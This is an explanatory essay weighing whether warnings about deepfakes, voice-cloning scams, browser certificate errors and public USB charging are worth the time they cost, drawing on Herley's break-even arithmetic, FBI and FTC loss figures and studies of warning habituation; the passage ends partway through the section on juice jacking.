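# Which warnings about deepfakes and AI scams are worth the attention and friction they cost

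## How to tell whether a warning is worth its cost

A deepfake is a picture, video or sound recording, made or altered with artificial intelligence, in which a real person appears to say or do something that never happened. Voice cloning, the audio version, uses a sample of someone's recorded speech to produce new sentences in the same voice. Criminals use both, along with chat programs that write fluent text on demand, mostly to run old frauds more cheaply or more convincingly. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes the main uses. Romance scammers generate fake profiles and scripts. Investment fraudsters fabricate endorsements by celebrities and chief executives, and hold thousands of slightly different conversations at the same time. In what the FBI calls a distress scam, callers imitate the voice of a relative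 in trouble who urgently needs money. Other scammers pose as an employee's boss and tell the employee to wire money.

Governments, banks and newspapers have responded to deepfakes and AI scams with a great deal of advice and a growing number of warnings. Advice is a general instruction given in advance, such as "agree on a family code word". A warning is a message shown at the moment of possible risk, such as a notice before a bank transfer. Friction is the extra time or steps that a warning or safeguard adds to a task. For example, a bank that holds a payment overnight imposes friction even on a customer who never reads the notice explaining why. Advice takes time and attention from everyone who follows it, whether or not a scammer ever calls, while a warning affects only the people who see it.

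Nearly all the people who see a safety message about a rare harm were never going to lose anything. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, based a calculation on this in 2009.

### Herley's sum

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that computer users were right to choose weak passwords and click through warnings. Security specialists had long complained that users did this out of laziness.

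Suppose that a fraction *p* of users fall victim to some attack each year, and that each victim suffers a harm *H*, in money or in hours. Advice that lowers the yearly chance of harm by Δp is then worth Δp·H to the average user. Advisers usually stop at this point, and count any advice with a Δp above zero as good advice. Herley adds the other side of the account, the effort of everyone who complies. Advice pays only if

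cost per person per year < Δp · H

Advice cannot prevent more than all of the harm, so Δp cannot exceed *p*. Even advice that works perfectly therefore does more damage than the attack if it costs more than p·H. This limit, expressed in minutes per person per year, is the break-even time.

Herley's first example is an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim 10 hours to clear up. The average user loses six minutes a year, or 0.98 seconds a day, so all the precautions against the attack combined are worth at most 0.98 seconds of a user's time each day.

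Herley then considered phishing, the use of fake emails and websites to steal passwords. In earlier work with Dinei Florêncio, he had estimated American phishing losses at $60 million a year. Divided among 180 million adults online, that is 33 cents each, which he equates to 2.6 minutes at the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, though the correct figure is closer to 2.8. At twice the minimum wage, the rate he uses elsewhere in the paper, the time falls to about 1.4 minutes. Users were then advised to check the web address of each page for signs of forgery, which nobody can do in two minutes a year.

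Counting victims' time instead of their money gives much the same answer. Herley used a victimisation rate of 0.37% a year and again 10 hours of clearing up per victim, which averages 2.22 minutes per user per year. A user who spends one minute a day reading web addresses spends 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long.

The $60 million is the least reliable figure here, since it comes from Herley's own earlier estimate and other estimates were higher. But the conclusion would hold even if phishing losses had been ten times as large, because the allowance at minimum wage would still have been under half an hour a year, while a minute a day adds up to six hours.

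Herley argues that sensible people give such advice because they treat other people's time as free. He valued an hour from every online American at $2.6 billion in total, and a minute a day at $15.9 billion a year. Whoever publishes a safety tip bears almost none of this cost. Publishers also gain nothing by withdrawing an old tip and risk blame if they do, so lists of tips only grow. When Herley wrote, the US government's computer emergency team offered 51 tips, each leading to at least a page of text.

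He wanted advisers to estimate how many people an attack actually affects, aim their advice at the people most at risk, drop advice that no longer helps, and rank the rest by importance.

### The same sum for AI scams

The FBI counted just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The table shows four of the bureau's loss figures divided among roughly 270 million American adults. An error of five million in that rounded population figure would change each result by about 2%. The table also shows the break-even time at Herley's $14.50 an hour and at $37, which is close to average hourly pay in the US private sector in early 2026. The break-even time is shorter at the higher wage because each minute of attention is worth more.

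| Reported US losses, 2025 | Total | Per adult | Break-even time per year at $14.50 an hour | At $37 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress scams | just over $5 million | 2 cents | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| AI-related investment scams | $632 million | $2.34 | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| All AI-related complaints | $893 million | $3.31 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| All investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $32 | 2.2 hours | 52 minutes |

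These figures are upper limits because they assume the advice prevents every dollar of loss. Advice that stopped one in ten AI-related investment losses would be worth about a minute a year at the lower wage. If every adult took a half-hour lesson on deepfakes each year, their time would be worth more than twice the total reported AI-related losses. Advice about distress scams is worth about as much time as it takes to read a headline about them.

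In the investment row, *p* is very small and *H* is very large. The FBI received 4,356 complaints about investment scams that mentioned AI, or one for every 62,000 adults, and the average loss was about $145,000. Multiplying *p* by *H* gives an expected loss of $2.34 per adult. Advice about such a rare but severe harm will waste the time of almost everyone who follows it, though it will save a few people from ruin.

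The value of advice depends heavily on how much fraud it covers. Total losses from investment fraud are nearly fourteen times the losses in cases where victims mention AI. A rule such as "never invest through someone who first contacted you online" applies to all investment fraud, while a rule about spotting a faked celebrity applies to only part of it. Advice to check who is really calling also applies to fake technical support ($2.1 billion) and fake officials ($798 million). Combined losses from those two, with or without AI, would justify up to 45 minutes a year at the lower wage.

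### How far the numbers can move

Most fraud victims never tell an official body. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, cited survey research on this in its testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The FBI's totals must therefore be too low, though it is harder to say by how much.

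The FTC (2025) tried to correct its 2024 total of $12.8 billion in reported losses for underreporting. It relied on a study that matched the customers named in nine of its court cases against its complaint records. The study found that 2.0% of victims had reported their loss in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% had in the other cases. The agency divided $154 million of small reported losses by 0.02 and the other $12.6 billion by 0.067, and got a total of $195.9 billion. When it instead assumed that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had reported it, the total was $31.3 billion.

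Those estimates differ sixfold, almost entirely because nobody has measured how often people who lose $10,000 or more report it. Losses of that size made up 93% of the reported money, but none of the nine court cases had an average loss that large. The range has not narrowed since. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) gives the agency's figures for people aged 60 and over in 2025 as $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion.

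AI-related investment scams, with their average loss of $145,000, fall squarely in the unmeasured bracket. If all such victims report, the break-even time at $14.50 stays at ten minutes. If 6.7% do, it rises to 2.4 hours. For all AI-related complaints the corresponding range is roughly 14 minutes to 3.4 hours. The Consumer Federation of America, in *The Scam Economy*, picks a point in between. This advocacy group multiplies the FBI's losses by 7.1, and in *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) it put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, which would allow a little over an hour and a half. (The group describes the $6.3 billion as an addition to its total of $148 billion, but the FBI's AI figure is already part of the total that the group multiplied.)

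So the uncertainty is large, and it matters more for some advice than for other advice. A ten-minute conversation once a year could be worth the time on fairly ordinary assumptions, if it works. A minute of vigilance a day adds up to six hours a year, which is too much for AI-related fraud even at the 6.7% reporting rate. For distress scams, the FBI gives no number of complaints, so the average loss is unknown. With the 2.0% rate, the harshest correction in the FTC's method, five seconds becomes just under four minutes.

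The AI label is unreliable too. The FBI applies it to any complaint that mentions AI, so the count misses victims who never realised a voice was synthetic and includes victims of bogus "AI trading" products, though perhaps no deepfake was involved. Investment losses labelled as AI-related came to $632 million, out of a total of more than $8 billion, and the bureau takes the gap as a sign that many victims don't notice the AI. Some surely don't, but the gap would also appear if most investment scammers didn't use AI, and the complaints don't provide enough information to tell which explanation is right.

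The FBI also doesn't make clear whether the distress figure covers only calls with cloned voices. The figure appears in the bureau's chapter on AI, right after a description of voice cloning, but the sentence refers to distress scams in general. If it covers all of them, the voice-cloning part is less than $5 million. The FBI files distress scams under confidence and romance fraud, where AI-related losses came to $19 million. Even if all of that had gone to callers with cloned voices, the break-even time would be 18 seconds.

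Money is also a poor measure of some of these harms. In 2025 the FBI received more than 11,000 reports of sextortion, the threat to publish intimate images, from people under 20. Their losses averaged about $115, which understates the harm. Not all of those cases involve AI, but extortion is the second most common type of AI-related complaint, with 1,764 complaints, and it accounts for only a third of one per cent of the money lost. Any ranking by dollars will therefore push it to the bottom. Leaving out distress matters less for AI fraud as a whole, because adding $10,000 of distress to each of the 22,364 complaints would raise the total by a quarter. Advice can also do harm besides taking up time, by causing worry or leading a grandmother to hang up on her real grandson.

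An average also treats $145,000 taken from one retired person as equal to a twentieth of a cent taken from every adult in the country. Few people do, which is why they buy insurance that costs more than the expected loss. Someone who would pay double the expected loss for insurance against ruin should also be willing to spend double the break-even time on a warning.

The table also counts only the losses that remain despite the precautions people already take. Those losses are the most that new advice could prevent, but they are a poor measure of what existing advice prevents. If people stopped hanging up on strangers who ask for their bank details, losses would presumably rise, so a small remaining loss is weak evidence for abandoning a precaution that most people take. Losses also change quickly. The FBI's total rose 26% in a year, and its figures for people over 60 have no AI category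 before 2025, so there is no trend in that group's AI losses to project forward.

Herley also sided with users because, in his account, banks bore most of the losses. American rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reported it within two days, and large banks promised to refund the full amount, so a user who avoided phishing was saving the bank's money. This argument often doesn't apply to authorised payment fraud, in which the scammer tricks the victim into making the payment. Whether the victim gets anything back then depends on the country's reimbursement rules and the means of payment. According to the FTC, Americans reported losing the most in 2025 through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency.

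This doesn't change the break-even times, because the table counts every dollar lost, whoever bears it. It does weaken the case for calling users rational when they ignore advice, because a customer who stands to lose their savings has a reason to listen that Herley's customer lacked.

### Whether people weigh the cost

Herley inferred from people's behavior that they roughly weigh costs and benefits, but he did not test this. Elissa Redmiles, Michelle Mazurek and John Dickerson tested it in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (2018), using a simulated online bank account that put participants' own study earnings at risk. Participants learned how likely a break-in was and how much two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, would protect the account. Then they chose whether to turn it on. The researchers timed the extra step, valued that time at each person's estimated wage,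 and worked out which choice would have left each participant better off.

Slightly more than half of the participants chose the better of two options. That is not far above chance, and on its own it would be weak support for Herley. The stronger evidence is that participants chose better when the risk was higher, and that a model based on their past behaviour, their knowledge of the costs and, to a lesser degree, their awareness of the risk explained about 61% of the variation in their decisions. People seem to respond to costs and risks, but also to be strongly influenced by habit.

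The researchers also told participants the odds. In real life, nobody tells phone owners how likely the next call is to be a cloned voice, and people who can weigh a stated risk may still misjudge it badly when they have to guess it from the news. The researchers also calculated that imposing the same security step on everyone could produce a net loss, while adoption by people with higher risks or lower costs could produce a gain, which is consistent with Herley's call for targeting.

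Targeting a warning can reduce the total time people spend on it by orders of magnitude. Suppose a bank shows a one-minute warning once a year to the 1% of customers whose payments look most suspicious. That takes an average of 0.6 seconds per customer across the whole bank. Showing the warning to everyone would take a hundred times as long and, if the bank has chosen its 1% well, prevent little more fraud.

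### Base rates, false alarms and the effort budget

Choosing well is difficult because the base rate, the share of all calls, videos or payments that are fraudulent, is so low. Suppose, using invented figures, that a woman is very good at detecting cloned voices. She recognises 90% of them and wrongly suspects only 5% of genuine ones. Suppose also that one call in 10,000 from a "relative" is fake. In a million such calls, she would catch 90 of the 100 fakes, but she would also suspect about 50,000 of the 999,900 genuine calls. When she thinks a call is fake, she is right about once in 560 times.

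Each of the other 559 is a false alarm: a warning about, or suspicion of, something genuine. False alarms take time. If she gets a thousand calls a year from family and suspects 50 of the genuine ones, and it takes two minutes to check each, she spends 100 minutes a year on checking alone. So the left-hand side of Herley's inequality needs a second term:

time spent following the advice + (false alarms per year × time per false alarm) < Δp · H

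When a fraud is rare, following a warning about it can easily take more effort than reading it. "Be suspicious of unexpected calls" takes seconds to read, but people who follow it have to question every unexpected call, including the genuine ones.

By the same arithmetic, catching fakes does not prove skill. Somebody who distrusts every call will catch all 100 fakes in the example without being able to tell them from genuine calls. To measure discrimination, the ability to tell fake from genuine, a test must include genuine items and count the mistakes on them. Herley cites 2007 work by Anandpara and colleagues, which found that many phishing quizzes measured fear, not the ability to tell good sites from bad.

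False alarms also reduce Δp through habituation, people's tendency to respond less to a warning they see repeatedly. Researchers have measured this effect in detail for web browser warnings. A message that stops one customer in ten during a trial may stop far fewer a year later, after it has appeared before every harmless payment in between.

Herley borrows from Beautement, Sasse and Wonham the idea of a "compliance budget", a limit on the total effort that people will put into following instructions. Once people reach that limit, new advice displaces old. He compares advisers to villagers who overgraze a common pasture, since each tip may do some good but together they demand more effort than people will give. The drawbacks of a new tip therefore include the protection that people lose when they drop another one. For example, an older man might learn to look for odd blinking in videos, tire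 of the subject, and skip the leaflet warning against moving money to a "safe account". He may end up worse off even though both pieces of advice were sound.

This last cost is real but hard to measure, because no simple figure exists for anyone's effort budget, and it probably differs a good deal between people. It is still a reason to apply a stricter standard than the one in the break-even table. A tip whose benefit barely justifies the time it takes is likely to be a net loss once it crowds out something better.

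### What counts as evidence that a warning works

Advisers most often fail to estimate Δp, the amount by which a warning lowers the chance of harm. The FBI's figures give some idea of *p* and *H*, and the cost can be measured with a stopwatch. Estimating Δp requires comparing people who received the warning with similar people who did not. Studies that do this measure very different outcomes, and the kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows.

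1. **Real losses and behaviour in the field.** The best study assigns real customers at random to see a warning or not, and then counts the money they lose. Few organisations can do this, and fewer publish it. Counting what people do in the field, such as cancelling a payment, comes next. It needs some check on how many of the cancelled payments were genuine.
2. **Simulated choices.** Participants decide about an invented payment or account, sometimes with real money at stake, as in the experiment by Redmiles and colleagues. They know that they are in a study, and no one is frightening them on the telephone.
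3. **Quiz scores.** Participants sort fake items from genuine ones. Often about half the items are fake, a base rate thousands of times higher than in life, and the participants are looking for fakes because somebody asked them to.
4. **Self-report.** People say that they found a warning useful, or that they would call back before sending money. Victims of fraud would mostly have said so as well.
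5. **Expert opinion.** Specialists know a great deal about how an attack works. Herley's complaint is that they reason from the worst case, which overstates the average harm by a factor of 1/*p*. For phishing, with *p* at 0.37%, that is a factor of 270.

The order is not rigid. A careful simulation with random assignment can be stronger evidence than a bank's announcement that fraud fell after it introduced a new screen, since fraud may have fallen for other reasons or moved to another bank. Low-ranking evidence can also be enough when the burden is close to nothing. For example, a setting that a phone company changes once for everybody needs less proof than a habit that 270 million people must keep up.

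Folklore advice is advice that people repeat as fact even though the harm is undocumented or the remedy is unproven. In Herley's terms, either *p* or Δp is unknown and may well be zero, while the advice certainly takes attention and adds friction.

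## Browser security warnings and how people stop noticing them

Browser makers can count how many people act on a warning, a number that advisers usually have to guess. If users agree to share the data, Chrome and Firefox record how often a security warning appears and whether the person turns back or clicks through to the page anyway. These counts run to many millions, which makes browser warnings the best-measured case of warning fatigue.

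### What the warnings mean

A malware or phishing warning means the page is on a list of known dangerous sites or loads something from a site on that list. Chrome and Firefox get the list from Google's Safe Browsing service. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes the service's false alarms as rare enough to ignore, so the right response is nearly always to leave the page.

A certificate warning is harder to interpret. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, the website presents a certificate that confirms its identity and is signed by a recognised authority. The browser warns the user if the certificate has expired, belongs to a different site or has an unknown signer. The warning could mean that somebody on the network between the user and the site is impersonating the site to read or alter the traffic. But the same warning appears when an administrator forgets to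 renew a certificate, and the browser usually can't distinguish this mistake from an attack.

Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017), in *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, investigated the causes of 361 million certificate errors that Chrome users had volunteered to report over a year. Their software could explain about two-thirds of them. On Windows, a third of reports came from computers whose clocks were wrong, which made valid certificates seem to have the wrong dates. On Android, 36% came from websites that did not send all the certificates a phone needs for the check. Wi-Fi login pages, office and school web filters and antivirus programs caused others. Governments ran 65 of the 100 websites whose own mistakes produced the most reports, and the researchers worried that this trains people to click through warnings on pages where they pay their taxes.

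The reports can't show how many warnings concerned real attacks, because an attacker who controls the connection can also block the report. Weinberger and Felt say in *A Week to Remember* (2016) that the true attack rate is unknown, but they believe false alarms are much more common. In 2009, Herley argued that practically all certificate errors were false alarms.

### How the base rate decides what a warning is worth

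Let *b* be the base rate, here the share of connections that are under attack. Let *s* be the share of attacked connections on which the browser shows a warning, and *f* the share of harmless connections on which it shows one anyway. Then

share of warnings that are true = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

Acer and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of 1.54% for *f*. The attack rates in the table below are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. The table also assumes that the browser catches every attack (*s* = 1).

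| Per million connections | True warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 attacked, *f* = 1.54% | 10 | 15,400 | 1 in 1,541 |
| Same attacks, a quarter fewer false warnings | 10 | 11,550 | 1 in 1,156 |
| Same attacks, *f* = 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 100 attacked, *f* = 1.54% | 10,000 | 15,246 | 2 in 5 |

Under the first row's assumptions, someone who ignores every certificate warning is right 1,540 times out of 1,541. Heeding every warning would be worthwhile only if one attack did more harm than giving up 1,540 harmless pages. Acer and colleagues expected their repairs to Chrome to remove about a quarter of the false warnings, which would hardly change this. False warnings would have to become more than a hundred times rarer for even one warning in 11 to be true.

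The last row describes a hostile network. Syrian internet users saw certificate warnings when the country's telecom ministry allegedly intercepted their connections to Facebook. A dissident there would have had good reason to take seriously the same warning that a shopper in Ohio could reasonably find tiresome.

### From the laboratory to the field

Early experiments suggested that most users ignored browser security warnings. In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues asked 100 people to look up information online and showed them certificate warnings along the way. Among those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7, 90% clicked through to their bank's website, compared with 55% of those using Firefox 3, whose warning was harder to get past. The rates were slightly higher for a university library's website, at 60% to 100%.

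Sotirakopoulos and colleagues later repeated the study and also found high click-through rates, 72% and 80% for the two browsers they tried. But more than 40% of their participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. A 2007 study of a banking site also suggested that study conditions can raise the rate. Overall, 53% of its participants clicked through, but only 36% of those logging in with their own passwords did.

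Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by counting 25.4 million warnings that browsers showed during ordinary use in the spring and early summer of 2013. The table gives the share that users clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded most of the warnings in five of the six cases. This is strong evidence against the old claim among security specialists that people will always choose dancing pigs over security. For malware and phishing, the share of warnings heeded comes fairly close to measuring protection, because nearly all of those warnings were true. People turned back at 77% to 93% of them. The study had no comparison group without warnings, so it can't show how many of those people would otherwise have been harmed. Some would surely have looked at the phishing page without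 typing anything.

In both browsers, people heeded the accurate warnings far more often than the inaccurate ones. This would fit with false alarms reducing trust, but the screens also differed in design, and a website you use every day is harder to give up than an unfamiliar page.

The 37-point gap between Firefox and Chrome on certificate warnings is less informative than it looks. The Firefox figure rests on only 10,976 warnings, all shown to people using test versions. Firefox also remembered by default that a user had accepted a faulty certificate, whereas Chrome showed the warning again. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a woman who turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times. Her click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, even though she behaved the same way in both. Chrome also blocked some important sites, such as PayPal, if their certificates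 were faulty. Those blocks don't count as warnings, which could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

The Chrome data also contain signs of fatigue. The most common certificate error, an unknown signer, made up 56% of the total. Users clicked through 82% of those warnings, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through 57% of the warnings about expired certificates, which were rarer, and took longer to do so. Users may have been more used to the unknown-signer warning, or they may have been surprised by the expired-certificate warning, which often appears on a site that worked the day before. Chrome users pressed the "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of certificate warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened the technical details.

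### A redesign that changed behaviour more than understanding

Google then tried to write a certificate warning that people would understand. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) replaced a technical paragraph with one plain sentence warning that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information, such as passwords or credit cards. (SSL is an old name for the encryption that certificates support.) The researchers compared the new text with four existing browser warnings in 7,537 one-question surveys.

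The results were poor. One question asked what might happen to somebody who ignored the error while checking email. With the new text, 49% correctly answered that a hacker might read the email, compared with 38% for Chrome's old text. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%. Another question asked what a hacker might see if the user ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% chose bank statements, and 65% chose everything on the list, including documents on their own computer.

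People heeded the warning much more often in the new layout, which had a bright blue button for going back to safety and hid the option to continue behind a small link marked "Advanced". For a month in 2014, the researchers randomly assigned some users of Chrome's test versions to different warnings. People heeded 30.9% of the old warnings, 32.1% of those with the new text in the old layout, and 58.3% of those with the new text and new layout. After Google released the design to everyone, the rate among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty can't explain much of the rise.

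This is unusually good evidence that a safe default changes what people do, even when they don't understand the danger. It is less clear whether it made them better off. In the first 26 days after the release, the 25-point rise meant that users heeded about five million more warnings, most of them probably for harmless sites. Some people must have given up on a page they needed. Others may have opened it in another browser, which the researchers couldn't measure, but they watched Google's help pages and saw no complaints from users who couldn't find the link. Herley's calculation would require weighing all this inconvenience against the number of real attacks the redesign stopped, which nobody knows.

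### What repetition does to attention

Field counts can't show whether people who clicked through a warning had looked at it. Researchers centred on Brigham Young University have tried to measure attention directly, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a scan of brain activity. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014) found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply when people saw the same warnings again. They concluded that habituation is a natural result of how the brain works, not of laziness or carelessness.

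Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, showed 22 people security warnings and ordinary software screens, six times each. In most of the affected brain regions, the response kept falling through all six showings. Some regions reacted more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screens, but the reaction to warnings mostly faded at a similar rate. The 2014 study had found a steeper decline for warnings, so it is unclear whether the response to warnings fades faster than the response to other images, but it did not fade more slowly in either study.

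In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) put 15 people aged 19 to 29 in a scanner for about half an hour a day over five days. Each day the participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with ordinary software images, while a camera tracked their eyes. Their gaze settled on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline. Half of the warnings changed appearance between showings, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom, and attention to those fell more slowly.

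People at home don't see 160 warnings a day, and they can look at a warning without obeying it, so the group ran a second experiment. For three weeks, participants installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw an average of fewer than five permission warnings a day. They followed the warnings substantially less often as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) puts the benefit of varied warnings at "20 percent more of the time". The experiment was too short to show whether people eventually get used to the variation too.

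These experiments are hard to reconcile with the Chrome data. Most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, according to Felt and colleagues, and adherence held steady for months after the redesign. If attention partly recovers overnight, a month between warnings should restore much of it, so a typical user should hardly be tired of certificate warnings unless something else is tiring them.

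Ordinary notifications are a likely reason people stop noticing security warnings. A study of 40,000 Android users found that they received nearly 26 notifications a day, almost all of which a person can safely dismiss. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people who had grown used to a frequent, harmless notification gave less attention to a security warning they were seeing for the first time, and were less likely to obey it. The effect was stronger the more the two messages resembled each other, and the researchers ruled out general tiredness as the cause. A participant in an older phishing study described the same thing, saying that the warning "looked like warnings I see at work which I know to ignore".

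A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), confirmed the carry-over in two field experiments and an fMRI study. It also found that the carry-over shrinks when a warning looks different from ordinary notifications or requires a different action. A company that sends pointless notifications therefore depletes the same shared supply of attention as Herley's advisers. Labels for AI-generated content could have the same effect if they appear on every other post.

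### Asking less often

Varying the design of warnings slows habituation, but showing fewer of them removes part of its cause. Weinberger and Felt tested how long Chrome should remember a user's decision to click through a certificate warning. They randomly assigned users to six policies and recorded 1.6 million warnings. People heeded 56% of warnings when Chrome forgot the decision at the end of each browsing session, 70% when it remembered for a week, and 75% when it remembered for three months.

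This apparently large gain in attention could come entirely from showing fewer warnings. Suppose that remembering users' decisions for a week removes 19 of every 100 warnings, all of them repeats that the user would have clicked through again. People still heed the same 56 warnings, which are now about 70% of the remaining 81, although nobody has become more attentive. The researchers hoped that fewer false alarms would restore trust over time, but their experiment could not test this. Even so, sparing people a fifth of their interruptions is useful in itself.

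Remembering decisions for longer also makes mistakes last longer. As a rough measure of regret, the researchers counted how often people turned back when they met the same warning again after Chrome had forgotten their earlier choice. The figure rose from 16% with the session policy to 21% when Chrome remembered choices for a week and 26% when it remembered them for three months. Google chose the one-week policy and released it in September 2015. Chrome users then heeded 72% of certificate warnings, compared with 30% in 2013, before Google replaced both the warning and the policy.

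Telling people what is wrong also helps. When a user's clock was wrong, Acer and colleagues showed a message saying so instead of the general certificate warning. In 53% of cases the user corrected the clock before closing the message, against 3.9% with the general warning. The comparison was not randomised, and the clock message had no button for clicking through, but the gap is very large. It suggests that people who ignore a vague warning will often follow a specific instruction that solves their problem.

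Browsers can sometimes block a threat without showing a warning. In 2013, if a well-known site accidentally loaded an advertisement from a dangerous address, Firefox silently blocked the advertisement and showed the rest of the page, while Chrome covered the whole page with a malware warning. The share of malware warnings that Chrome users clicked through varied between 11% and 25% from week to week, while the Firefox rate barely changed. Akhawe and Felt think this was because people who trusted a familiar site didn't believe a warning about it. Silent blocking avoids that problem, and it suits cases in which the software is nearly always right. Blocking every site with a faulty certificate, by contrast, would have shut people out of many government websites.

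### When someone is urging the victim to click through

The findings on habituation should also apply to scam warnings, because they describe how people respond to warnings, whatever the danger. For example, habituation to other pop-ups will probably carry over to a bank's payment warning that looks like them.

The high rates of adherence are less likely to carry over to scam warnings. A person who turns back from a malware page usually loses little and can look elsewhere, but a grandmother who believes her grandson is in a police cell thinks that turning back means abandoning him. Phishing warnings are the closest browser equivalent, because the email has often persuaded the victim before the warning appears, and people still heeded 82% to 91% of them. But a scammer on the phone, unlike an email, can respond to the victim's doubts. The scammer can say that a warning is about to appear, explain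 why it doesn't apply and stay on the line until the payment has gone through.

Extra steps may not help much once someone has decided to proceed. Akhawe and Felt found that 84% of Firefox users who made the first two clicks past a certificate warning also made the third, and they suggest that people decide once and then carry on. In a scam, the victim may have decided during the call, before any warning appears. A specific message could still work if it describes the trick the caller is using at that moment, as the clock message described the user's actual problem. Automatic blocking is less vulnerable to persuasion because the victim can't click through it, though the caller can still ask for the money by another route.

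## Public charging ports and public Wi-Fi: what folklore advice costs

Warnings about juice jacking, which means stealing data from a phone or infecting it through a public USB charger, are harder to defend than browser warnings. Most certificate warnings are false alarms, but the attacks behind browser warnings do happen. Government agencies have warned travellers about juice jacking since 2019, and nobody has identified a confirmed victim.

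### From a conference kiosk to an airport warning

A USB cable carries data as well as power, so a phone charging from an unfamiliar socket may also be exchanging data with an unfamiliar computer. In August 2011, Brian Markus and two fellow researchers set up a free charging kiosk at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, to make this point. Security journalist Krebs (2011), whose headline gave juice jacking its name, reported that at least 360 people plugged in over three and a half days. The screen then turned red and displayed a warning not to trust public kiosks with their phones.

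The danger was real at the time. Markus said most smartphones would "just connect and dump off data". Two years later, according to Communications of the ACM's *Juice Jacking*, Georgia Tech researchers built a charger that installed a malicious app on an up-to-date Apple device within a minute. Apple and Google have since changed their software to require the owner's permission before a phone exchanges data with a computer.

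The official warnings came later. In November 2019 the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office told travellers that criminals were loading malware onto charging stations. TechSpot noted that the office had no instances to point to. *Juice Jacking (Los Angeles County District Attorney)* (Uchill, 2019), a journalist's public records request, asked for any documents describing incidents, statistics or concerns, and the office answered that it had none. The office's own warning should have counted as a "concern", so the search may have been careless, but the warning didn't describe a specific case either.

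The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, published its own page that year. The digital-rights group EFF found that the page's only source was the Los Angeles warning, and that the FCC later deleted the reference, which made the FCC look like the original source. On April 6, 2023, the FBI's Denver office tweeted that people should avoid free charging stations in airports, hotels and shopping centres. The FBI told Snopes (2023) that the tweet was a standard public service post based on the FCC's warning. After the press picked up the tweet, the FCC updated its page and tweeted a warning too (Krebs, 2023), so newspaper readers would have seen two federal agencies confirming each other.

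The FCC also wrote on its page that it was "not aware of any confirmed instances of it occurring", according to a copy in Brown's *Planning to travel?* (2023). Few news stories repeated this statement.

Details changed as the story spread. The Houston Methodist hospital's advice page, *Use Caution with Public USB Stations*, mentions cases "on the East Coast" and an FBI alert. But the alert was about a device disguised as a USB charger that picked up signals from wireless keyboards, and had nothing to do with charging a phone. The technology site 9to5Mac told readers that juice jacking "has been happening for years now".

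In March 2025 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, told travellers on Facebook not to plug their phones directly into airport USB ports. The FCC had taken down its warning page by the end of November 2025, but The Sentinel's *Juice Jacking Alert* (2026) reported in November 2026 that India's national cybersecurity agency was still issuing the warning. Three weeks later, *Is It Time To Rethink Using Public Airport USB Charging Ports?* (Johnson, 2026) quoted the security company ESET: "No real-world attack has ever been documented."

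### How much the missing cases prove

The lack of confirmed cases limits how common the crime can be, though it doesn't prove that there were none, since a victim might never learn where an infection came from. If each of 270 million American adults spent one minute a year on the advice, the time would be worth about $65 million at Herley's $14.50 an hour. If a typical victim lost $10,000, the advice would have to prevent 6,500 cases a year to justify that time. A rigged charger stays in one place and can attack one phone after another, so thousands of cases a year would surely have led somebody to find one by now.

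Card skimming, in which thieves attach hidden readers to cash machines and petrol pumps, is a useful comparison. AARP, the American association for older people, cites an FBI estimate that skimming costs consumers and banks more than $1 billion a year. A loss of that size would justify each adult spending about 15 minutes a year on precautions.

Defenders of the USB advice have some reasonable points. Markus told Krebs in 2023 that the risk might be higher than a decade earlier because the equipment had become small and cheap. A cable with a hidden transmitter, made for professional security testers, cost $180. In 2025, researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria showed that a malicious charger could bypass the protections on phones from several makers. Most of the makers were fixing the flaw, but fixes don't reach every phone. Some Android manufacturers are slow to pass on updates,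 according to Malwarebytes' *Juice jacking warnings are back, with a new twist* (2025).

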